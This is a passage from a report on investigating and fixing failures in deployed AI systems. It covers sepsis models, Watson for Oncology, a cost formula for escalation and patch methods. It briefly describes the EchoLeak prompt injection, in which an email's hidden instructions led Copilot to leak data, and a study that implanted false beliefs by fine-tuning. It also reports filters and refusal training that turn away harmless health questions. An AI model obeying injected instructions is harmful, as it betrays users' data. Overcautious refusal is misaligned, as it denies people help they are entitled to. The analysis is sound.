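Many causes that seem impossible to find lie outside the network, in the documents the software looks up, its standing instructions or a recent change of settings. The pharmacy chatbot's tables are one example. Checking these things takes days rather than months. When the cause is inside the network, a team can still protect users without explaining the fault. It can work out which questions fail, switch off that topic and add the questions to the tests for the next model, which may have inherited the fault. But if the failures are scattered and follow no pattern, the team can't do this, and the argument for patching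 still holds.

### When investigation becomes the cheaper choice

With a few estimates, a team can compare the cost of investigating with the cost of continuing to patch. Let *I* be the cost of an investigation and repair, and *q* the chance that they remove the cause. Let *c* be the cost of each reported recurrence, *r* the number of reported recurrences a year, and *T* the number of years the system will stay in use. Without an investigation, future recurrences cost *c* × *r* × *T*. An investigation saves, on average, the fraction *q* of that sum, so it pays for itself when

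*r* > *I* / (*q* × *c* × *T*)

The team has to contain the reported failure either way, so the cost of the first patch drops out.

Suppose the pharmacy chain expects an investigation and repair to cost £12,000, with a 60% chance of success, and plans to keep the chatbot for two years. Each further complaint about the same fault costs £1,000 in staff time to check, patch and answer. Investigating breaks even at 12,000 / (0.6 × 1,000 × 2), or ten complaints a year, so a manager who expects three or four would keep patching.

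This leaves out the harm to children. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of leading to a poisoning, and a poisoning costs the family, the health service and the chain £500,000 in total, poisonings add £5,000 to the average cost of a wrong answer. If parents and pharmacists report only one wrong answer in ten, each report represents ten wrong answers and £50,000 of expected harm.

| What the chain counts | Cost per reported recurrence | Reported recurrences a year at which investigation becomes cheaper |
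|---|---|---|
| Staff time only | £1,000 | 10 |
| Staff time and harm, if people report every wrong answer | £6,000 | 1.7 |
| Staff time and harm, if people report one wrong answer in ten | £51,000 | 0.2 |

On the last line, a single report every five years is enough. The chain's own accounts would show mainly staff time, because other people bear most of the harm unless they sue. A manager can therefore stay within budget by patching, even when patching costs everyone combined far more than an investigation would.

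The same formula also favors patching in some circumstances. If the fault lies deep in a neural network and the chance of removing it is 10% instead of 60%, the threshold on the second line rises from 1.7 to ten recurrences a year. If the chance is still 60% but the chain plans to replace the chatbot in six months, the threshold rises to about seven.

The least certain number is usually *r*, because at the first warning nobody knows how often the failure will recur. Testing variations of the question for a day gives a rough estimate. If parents ask about children's doses 2,000 times a month and tests suggest that 5% of the answers are wrong, there are about 1,200 wrong answers a year. Even if people report only one in ten, that is about 120 reports a year, far above every threshold in the table.

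### A rule for escalation

Few teams will do this calculation for every complaint, so they need a simpler rule. After containing the failure, one person spends up to a working day reproducing it and varying the input. The team then investigates if any of these four conditions holds:

1. *Severity.* The output could plausibly lead to death, serious injury or other lasting harm. One confirmed report is enough, however rare the failure seems.

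2. *Likely reach.* Other wordings or similar cases fail too, and the harm is more than a nuisance.

3. *Unexplained mechanism.* Nobody can show which script, document, setting or change produced the output. A plausible guess does not count. Since some causes can't be found at a reasonable cost, this condition alone justifies only a short search, perhaps three days, after which somebody decides whether to continue.

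4. *A second report of the same kind.* The team compares the subject and the type of harm, not the wording. An adult dose of ibuprofen for a child is the same kind of failure as an adult dose of paracetamol, even if the first patch worked perfectly. Reports from other operators count too.

If none of the four conditions holds, the team patches the output and records what it tested, who decided to stop and why. The fourth condition depends on these records, because staff can't recognize a second report if they have never heard of the first.

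If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for one shop because somebody mistyped it, the error meets none of the conditions, and correcting the entry is enough. The chest-pain answers that David Watkins reported to Babylon meet the first condition. Tessa's snack advice would have warranted a short search under the third condition, and the next complaint about its advice would have warranted a full investigation under the fourth.

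No standard sets these limits, and a hospital may want stricter ones than a shop. The person who applies them should not be someone whose release an investigation would delay. If the rule selects more failures than the staff can investigate, they should start with the most severe and keep containment in place for the others, even if that means the chatbot answers no questions about doses for a month.

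## Finding the cause

A team that decides to investigate already knows that the system fails on certain inputs, and perhaps roughly how often. It has to find something it can change to stop those failures. The bad output is a poor guide to the cause, because quite different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

### Where a cause can lie

When the invented pharmacy chatbot gave an adult dose for a four-year-old, the fault lay in how the software cut up the leaflets. But the pharmacist's letter would have read the same if the model had learned mostly from text about adults, or if an instruction to keep answers short had made it drop the line about age. These are the main places to look:

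| Place | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Developers label patients as having sepsis only if the hospital billed for it | Errors cluster in cases where experts disagree with the labels |
| Objective (what training rewards) | Training rewards answers that users like | The system does well on the developer's own measure while experts judge the same outputs to be bad |
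| Configuration | A standing instruction or a threshold | The failure stops when someone changes that setting and nothing else |
| Retrieved sources | A leaflet whose table has lost its headings | Logs show that the model received a faulty passage, and it answers correctly when given the right one |
| An update | A supplier adds a feature that composes answers | The failures began on the day of the change, and the previous version does not fail |
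| Patient population | A hospital treats sicker patients than those in the training data | The same software does worse at some sites or with some groups |
| Surrounding workflow | An alert arrives after the doctor has started treatment | The output is correct but comes too late, or reaches someone who can't act on it |

A team can test some of these explanations in an afternoon by giving the model the complete table, removing the instruction or loading last month's version. Explanations that involve training data or objectives are harder to test, because the decisive test is to retrain the model with the suspected part changed. Few teams can afford that, so they usually look for indirect evidence, such as whether the errors occur where the explanation predicts.

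An update can alter any of the other items in the table. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that xAI traced this to a change in the standing instructions. The cause was fairly easy to find because one odd topic had suddenly appeared everywhere. When a developer changes several things at once, as OpenAI did in the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even the developer may be unsure which change was responsible.

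Engineers at Microsoft face the same difficulty. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents in the company's services from June 2020 to February 2024. They found unexpected model outputs could come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, bugs or misuse. Of the serious incidents they studied closely, 27.2% originated in infrastructure, 24.5% in configuration and 21.5% in bugs. The rest came from customers' use of the service and operators' mistakes.

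Although bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. In 22.4% they improvised a fix for the symptom, sometimes without knowing the cause, compared with 54.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. These percentages describe how engineers restored the service, and the engineers may have repaired the code later. Only 14.5% of the incidents involved bad output, and most of the others were slow or failed services. The researchers chose incidents that already had a detailed root-cause analysis, so their figures can't show how often engineers looked for a cause and found none.

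### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for investigating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the conditions behind it. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- *System factors* are present wherever people use the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.
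- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear request, a tool that was unavailable or a web page with false content.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term describes an agent's observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

The cognitive error comes last in the chain, and the other factors help explain it. The pharmacy's chatbot is simpler than an agent, but the framework fits it well enough. The code that splits the tables is a system factor, the redesigned leaflets are a contextual factor, and giving a dose without stating the age it applies to is an error of understanding. An investigator who stops at that error will conclude that the model made a mistake. Separating the causes also shows who can act on each, since the supplier can change the code and the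 pharmacy can change the leaflets.

These explanations are only hypotheses until someone checks them against records, and Ezell and colleagues list which records to keep. Activity logs should contain each component's inputs and outputs, including the documents supplied to the model and any written reasoning, with times and version numbers. System documentation should include a log of changes to the training and the code. For each tool, investigators need its version, what the agent tried to do with it, what it returned and any errors.

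EchoLeak, a security hole researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the records matter. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the scaffolding let both the instructions and the data through. It doesn't show whether Copilot misidentified the instructions as the user's or identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those errors might need different repairs. Microsoft fixed the hole, but Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the logs and the details of the fix to judge whether it was adequate.

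A model's written reasoning can help distinguish such errors, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Logs also contain private information, and companies delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Some approved business customers can arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing. The first warning about Tessa came seven months before the public failure, so under a 30-day limit nobody could have compared the logs from the two events. An operator that receives a warning should therefore save the relevant logs that day, before deciding whether to investigate.

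### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' patient-record software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The company's Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. In the Michigan hospitals, the software recalculated this score every 15 minutes.

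The best-known warning about the model was a statistical study, so there was no single bad output to remove. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, examined 38,455 hospitalizations there between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

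The researchers measured the model's discrimination, its ability to tell patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

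With the threshold at 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the alerts were right. In 183 of the cases it caught, or about one for every 38 alerts, the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have changed the treatment.

### Moving the threshold

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold. Epic said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

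The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Singh said that Michigan's hospitals used it for inpatients and that many other institutions used 5 or 6. Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own balance between false alarms and missed cases. But changing the threshold can't improve the AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Raising the threshold also couldn't have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases, because any patient who scores above a higher threshold also scores above 6.

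A rough calculation shows the size of the trade. Assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.63. At the false-alarm rate found in Michigan, these curves predict that the model catches just under 32% of sepsis cases. The true figure was 33%, so the approximation is a fair one. The first and last rows below are estimates from it:

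| Threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | about 310 (12%) | about 2,240 (88%) | about 1,800 | 15% |
| 6, as in the study | 843 (33%) | 1,709 (67%) | 6,128 | 12% |
| Lower | about 1,530 (60%) | about 1,020 (40%) | about 14,900 | 9% |

The higher threshold removes about 70% of the false alarms, which the nurses would notice, but the model also misses more than half of the cases it used to catch. Other researchers, quoted by EHRIntelligence, also found in practice that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but led to an unacceptable number of missed cases and made late detection worse.

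A new threshold is therefore a patch. It can end complaints about too many alerts, but the model remains just as poor at telling patients apart.

### Labels that followed the doctor

Singh proposed two causes, both in the data Epic used to develop the model. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, but billing practices differ between hospitals and do not reliably show who was ill. Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

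Suppose a patient's condition starts to worsen at noon, and a doctor suspects sepsis at six in the evening and orders antibiotics. The data put the onset at six, so the model learns what patients look like when doctors are about to act. If the doctor never recognizes the sepsis and the hospital never bills for it, the patient counts as free of sepsis. The model then learns to give low scores to similar patients, even though they are the ones who most need an alert.

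The model's poor results may also have come from its use of antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). When a score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, it is accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

If this explanation is right, the model should do much worse when researchers count only the scores it gave before clinicians suspected sepsis. A later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan's hospitals tested this. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when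 they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The labels may not have caused the drop. Early sepsis has vague symptoms, so any model would probably do worse at that stage. The disagreement with Epic is also partly about how to define sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the results of a locally trained sepsis model also varied considerably with the definition, so some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from using different definitions.

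The model's performance also depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes another study, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier outside evaluations. A hospital near the top of that range could truthfully have reported that the model worked well.

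### The nurses' complaint in 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's first COVID-19 patient arrived, its nurses reported too many sepsis alerts. The hospital paused the alerts to contain the problem, and an investigation followed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

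The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share of alerts even if the model was working as before. Singh also raised the possibility of dataset shift, a loss of accuracy when patients differ from those the developer used to build the model. He said the nurses' reports were the main reason for the study, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

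This study counted alerts but didn't check whether they were correct. The validation study did, using records that end in October 2019, so the model's weakness predated the pandemic. A return to normal patient numbers would have reduced the number of alerts without fixing that weakness.

The nurses could hardly have reported the missed cases, which were the more serious part of the problem. Unlike a false alarm, which interrupts someone's work, a missed case produces no alert, and a nurse who later learns that the patient had sepsis may not think of the software. To find the missed cases, researchers had to start with all the patients who had sepsis and look back at their scores.

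### Epic's revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before use. These changes addressed the labels and the differences between hospitals, although Epic had publicly blamed the researchers' threshold the year before.

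Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. A model can evidently do well at that stage, so the old version's poor results can't be due only to the difficulty of detecting sepsis early.

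This supports the diagnosis but doesn't confirm every part of it. Epic had also replaced the old formula with a more flexible type of model, and all four health systems had trained it on their own patients. Nobody can tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the new labels. To find out, Epic could train the new type of model once on the old labels and once on the new ones, then test both versions on the same patients.

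Most alerts are still false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or get many more false alarms. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

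By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organizations still used the original. A review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic responded that most of these studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defense of the version it sells now, but it offers little reassurance to hospitals still using the original.

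Epic has also defended the model by comparing it with older methods. Its director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model sent alerts for 27% fewer patients than a common scoring method. This may be true, but it doesn't show whether the remaining alerts were right.

### Watson for Oncology

Outsiders had to work out what was wrong with Epic's model, but at IBM a senior doctor wrote down the likely causes of the product's problems while the company was still selling it.

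IBM trained Watson for Oncology with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave two presentations about the system's faults, and the division's management shared the slides widely. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes the slides, according to which customers and IBM's own specialists had found multiple unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

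In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from a system test, not the care of a real patient. The slides did not mention harm to any patient.

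Norden largely blamed the training. It used "synthetic" cases, in which doctors had invented the patients, and there were only 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors had supplied the recommended treatments for each type of cancer. According to the slides, nobody had consulted statisticians about the number of cases, and some of the hospital's recommendations differed from national guidelines.

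Too few cases and the doctors' own preferences would cause different errors. If there were too few cases, Watson should fail on unusual patients, such as a man with lung cancer who is also bleeding. If the doctors' preferences were the problem, it should disagree with the guidelines even on common cases, and more cases from the same doctors would not help. For the first problem, Norden proposed using more cases, with minimum numbers set with statisticians' advice. For the second, he proposed basing recommendations on standard guidelines. The STAT report doesn't describe any experiment that separated the two causes, and it was not clear whether IBM adopted either remedy.

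Meanwhile, IBM's public statements were much more positive. The month Norden gave his first presentation, the division's general manager, Deborah DiSanzo, told STAT that doctors would revolt if IBM took the product away. In 2018 a senior vice president, John Kelly, said that Watson had absorbed all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients.

IBM told STAT that it had improved the product through continuous feedback, and that its 11 software releases in a year had included national guidelines for several cancers. This resembles Norden's second remedy, so the company may have acted on part of the diagnosis. The cancer centre defended the use of invented patients, saying real cases had come first, in 2014, but treatment standards changed too fast for historical records to keep up. That is a reasonable argument for invented cases, but it doesn't explain why there were so few.

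In August 2018 Kelly wrote that media reports had distorted and ignored facts, according to WRAL TechWire. He said 230 hospitals and health organizations used IBM's cancer tools, which had reached 84,000 patients. Neither figure measures the quality of the recommendations.

In the slides, Norden also explained why nobody had tested the product more rigorously. He wrote that IBM's studies, which measured how often Watson agreed with cancer doctors, were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". But he called a rigorous study at that point "a very high-risk endeavor", because its results could embarrass IBM or seriously damage its business. He left the company that August.

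### What went wrong with root-cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals around the world have used root-cause analysis for years to investigate serious incidents, often with disappointing results. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. An assistant had brought a second lens into the operating room, and the double-check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

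The investigation correctly identified the second lens in the room as a cause. But all the measures that Peerally and colleagues list asked people to take more care, and none kept a second lens out of the room. A developer does much the same when it finds a fault in the documents that a chatbot uses and only adds an instruction to check them carefully.

They also describe how investigators may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience" that spares the organization a change it would rather avoid. This problem has close parallels in AI. NEDA's first explanations for Tessa's weight-loss advice included "bad actors", which would have spared both the charity and its supplier. Epic blamed the threshold, a setting that its customers control. A convenient explanation can still be true, but the team should test it at least as hard as the others.

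Responsibility may also be spread so widely that nobody can fix the problem. Peerally and colleagues note that hospitals' investigations often fail to assign responsibility to outside suppliers, and that hospitals lack the power to make those suppliers change. Researchers at Michigan could show that the sepsis model worked badly, and the hospital there could pause the alerts, but only Epic could rebuild the model for everyone.

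Hospitals also tend to study incidents one at a time. This doesn't work for a risk score, because nobody expects the model to catch every patient, so one miss proves little. The faults in Epic's model became visible only over thousands of patients. With a chatbot, however, one reproducible bad answer can be enough to start an investigation.

The quality of the investigation is another weakness. Hospitals usually assign the work to local staff, who may have little training in it and must report within 60 days in the UK or 45 in the US. In a popular technique called the "five whys", investigators ask why something happened, then ask why about each answer. Card (2016) points out in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the World Health Organization and England's health service promote the technique, although its popularity does not rest on evidence that it works.

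At the pharmacy chain, an investigator using the five whys might trace the wrong dose to the cut table, then to the redesigned leaflet, and finally to the person who forgot to tell the web team. Those answers would be accurate, but they would miss a separate cause, the lack of tests for children's doses. They would also end with an individual, as hospital investigations often do.

Even a sound investigation may change nothing. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the actions their investigations recommend. They warn that an investigation can become a ritual that mainly produces a report, which lets the organization claim it has acted. With Watson for Oncology, a diagnosis of the system's problems circulated among managers for a year while the public claims about it stayed the same.

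The critics still support investigating. Peerally and colleagues call root-cause analysis promising and want hospitals to improve it by using specialist investigators, involving patients and relatives, and analyzing many incidents together. They also recommend looking for hazards before anything goes wrong. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a reply from a long-standing supporter of the method, says that root-cause analysis "is not dead". The weaknesses the critics describe are mostly in how hospitals carry out the analysis, which suggests that an AI team could avoid some of them.

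Independent investigations of public chatbots will be harder to arrange. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model without Epic's permission because their hospital held both the scores and the patients' records. The company that runs a public chatbot usually keeps the logs to itself, so outside investigators can collect bad answers but need the company's cooperation to find out what caused them.

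## Choosing a fix

A team can find the right cause and still choose a fix that doesn't address it, as the hospital with the spare lens did. For an AI system, the options range from blocking one phrase to taking the whole system offline. They differ in how many of the failing inputs they cover, how reliably they work, and what else they break.

### Blocked phrases and fixed replies

The narrowest fix is a list of blocked phrases. Ordinary code checks each question against the list before the AI handles it, and shows no answer if it finds a match. This always blocks listed phrases but misses other wordings. Such a list would explain why Google's removal of its liver-test summaries missed "lft reference range". Adding a phrase takes minutes, but a growing list needs upkeep and may block harmless questions.

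A fixed reply uses the same matching but shows text a person has written, such as a helpline number, so the user at least gets something to act on. Developers can catch more messages with a classifier that sorts them by meaning, though it will sometimes misjudge them. Writing the reply may take a specialist a day or two.

### Siri and the sexual assault hotline

The best-known fix of this kind followed a study of phone assistants, *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health* (Miner, Milstein and colleagues, 2016). In December 2015 and January 2016, the researchers tested Apple's Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana on 68 phones. They used nine statements and questions, three each on mental health, violence and physical health, and repeated each one until they got no new answers. They recorded whether the assistant recognized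 the problem, responded respectfully and gave a specific contact, such as a helpline.

The assistants handled suicide best. All but Cortana recognized "I want to commit suicide" as a cause for concern, and Siri and Google Now gave a helpline number. Only Cortana recognized "I was raped", and none of the four recognized "I am being abused" or "I was beaten up by my husband". One of S Voice's replies to "My head hurts" was "It's on your shoulders." Every assistant could repeat the words exactly, so speech recognition was not the problem. Apple already had a suitable kind of response in Siri's offer to call a suicide helpline, but had not extended it to other crises.

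The study appeared on 14 March 2016. From 17 March, Siri responded to "I was raped" with a link to the National Sexual Assault Hotline, according to CNN (2016). Apple had worked with RAINN, which runs the hotline, and one of the researchers, Eleni Linos, praised Apple's quick action. ABC11 reported that Siri now understood "I was raped" and "I am being abused". BUST's *Apple Updates Siri To Respond To Sexual Assault* adds that Apple took these and other phrases from those most common on RAINN's hotlines. The hotlines are a much better source of wordings than a research paper. Samsung said it had begun changing S Voice, and Google started a project to update Google Now's emergency responses, according to Business Insider.

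Four years later, another group of researchers tried 30 prompts on eight combinations of assistant and device. In *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts*, they judged 104 of the 240 responses appropriate. Siri on a phone did best, with 19 appropriate responses out of 30, including nine to the 14 prompts about safety. But no assistant responded appropriately to "My partner attacked me", which is close in meaning to two of the 2016 statements. The prompts and scoring differed from the earlier study's, so the totals don't measure how much Siri had improved.

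Chatbots built on large language models rarely refuse health questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports that four models refused between 0% and 0.44% of medical questions in nine languages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), only two of 20 models refused any of 610 conversations about mental health. One of them refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. The answers scored an average of 0.524 out of 1, so the models now reply to almost everything but often omit something important or get it wrong. Neither test covers phone assistants, so the results don't show how Siri would respond today.

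### An instruction in the system prompt

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The hypothetical pharmacy chain could add "Never state a dose for a child." Because the model interprets the meaning of a message, the instruction should also work when a parent writes "toddler", but the model isn't guaranteed to follow it.

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows, which is a problem for a team that answers every warning by adding another instruction. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models up to 20 instructions at once, drawn at random from 22 that software can check, such as a word limit or a required heading. With a single instruction, each model complied about 96% of the time. With 20, the models followed 60%, 43% and 20% of them. Some of this loss was unavoidable because certain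 instructions contradicted each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A sensible system prompt would contain fewer contradictions. But the models also broke rules they could have kept, and no error message appeared when they did. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules, and almost no reply obeyed every rule once there were 80 or more.

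Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that adherence to a single constraint falls by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% when there are several constraints. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that resetting the constraints partway through restores the original performance, but that performance then declines faster.

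Small changes in the request also affect whether a model follows it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 tasks, each in ten closely related versions. Some versions only rephrased the task, while others added a harmless extra request or changed a detail such as the word limit. GPT-5, the most reliable model, passed 95.9% of the original tasks but passed all ten versions of only about 78%. So on at least one task in six, it passed the original but failed a closely related version. The weakest model's score fell by 61.8%.

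Writing an instruction takes minutes, plus the time to rerun the tests. The instruction can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. If the chain later repairs the leaflets and nobody deletes the sentence about children, parents will still get no dose.

### A filter on the output

An output filter is a second program, often a smaller language model, that scores each reply before the user sees it and blocks those above a threshold. Because it checks the reply, it can catch a bad answer however the user phrased the question. But it can miss harm that depends on context. An adult dose of paracetamol looks like ordinary advice, and a filter would need the patient's age to detect that the dose is wrong for a child.

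A filter that does well on one set of examples may do badly on another. *HyperSafe* (2026) compares its own method with Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter. With Llama Guard 4, 6.5% of responses were still harmful on one test set and 53.6% on another. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the gap between the two test sets is large enough to take seriously.

Filters also block good answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributes Claude 4 Opus's high refusal rate on biology questions to such classifiers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as it did with the sepsis alerts. The developer must also run an extra computation on every reply, and a purpose-built filter needs labelled examples, which may take weeks to collect.

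### Training on the failing examples

Fine-tuning is a further round of training on chosen examples. A developer could show the model the pharmacist's question with the right answer, and training would adjust the numbers inside the model until it gave that answer. This changes the model's response to every input to some degree, but it may not improve the responses that need correcting.

For *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model one of these descriptions and asked for the name, it was almost never right. Without fine-tuning, the model scored close to 100% when the same sentences were in its prompt. Fine-tuning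 did about as well once the training data also included rephrasings and inferences that a language model had generated from the original sentences.

Reversing a fact is a harsh test, much harder for the model than answering a parent who writes "toddler." Still, the study suggests that a team that fine-tunes should train on many variations instead of the one reported question. It also suggests that if the system can look up the correct document, repairing that document may well work better than training the model on its contents.

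Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made a much larger effort at variation in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations. The trained model used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and kept to them when another model argued against them. It gave way more easily on claims that contradicted basic science. When the researchers used a persuasive system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the claims also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged.

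Correcting an error is probably easier than implanting a falsehood, so a developer might need fewer documents. Even so, correcting a single fact this way takes days or weeks and requires access to the model's training.

Training a model to refuse has nearly the opposite problem, because refusals spread too easily. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers altered a small Gemma model to refuse more requests about crime. Its refusal rate for those requests rose from 64% to 93%, but its rate across all the test's categories also rose, from 55% to 87%. The test consists largely of requests that a model arguably should refuse, so the spread did little harm there, but on a health website it could turn away patients. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), too many safety examples led models to reject harmless questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that a single example could restore safe behaviour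 that earlier fine-tuning had damaged, and that adding more made the model less useful. However, that model had been safe before, so the example may have revived behaviour it had already learned.

Some developers want a cheaper way to change behaviour between releases. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a short string of numbers that the software places in front of every input. For one Llama model, this adds only 0.003% to the parameter count. It made several models less toxic, while the plain instruction "Generate safe responses" helped little. The method is broader than a patch as this report uses the word, because it changes a whole kind of behaviour. But it works by imitating a safer model, so it can't supply a correct dose unless some other model already gives one.

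### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact inside a model without retraining it. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Grete Stern", "was married to" and "Horacio Coppola". They change the weights in the layers where the model seems to retrieve information about the subject, so that it produces a new object. This takes little computation compared with retraining, which explains its appeal to a team warned about one wrong fact.

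Early tests of model editing showed success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these tests overstated success. They gave the model the correct words as it produced its answer and cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any later errors. When an edited Llama 2 model had to answer questions normally, the average success rate of six methods was 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average fell to about 10%. Rewording the question reduced success only slightly on one set of facts, from 38.9% to 35.1% across the three models tested, but halved it on another, from 55.7% to 28.3%.

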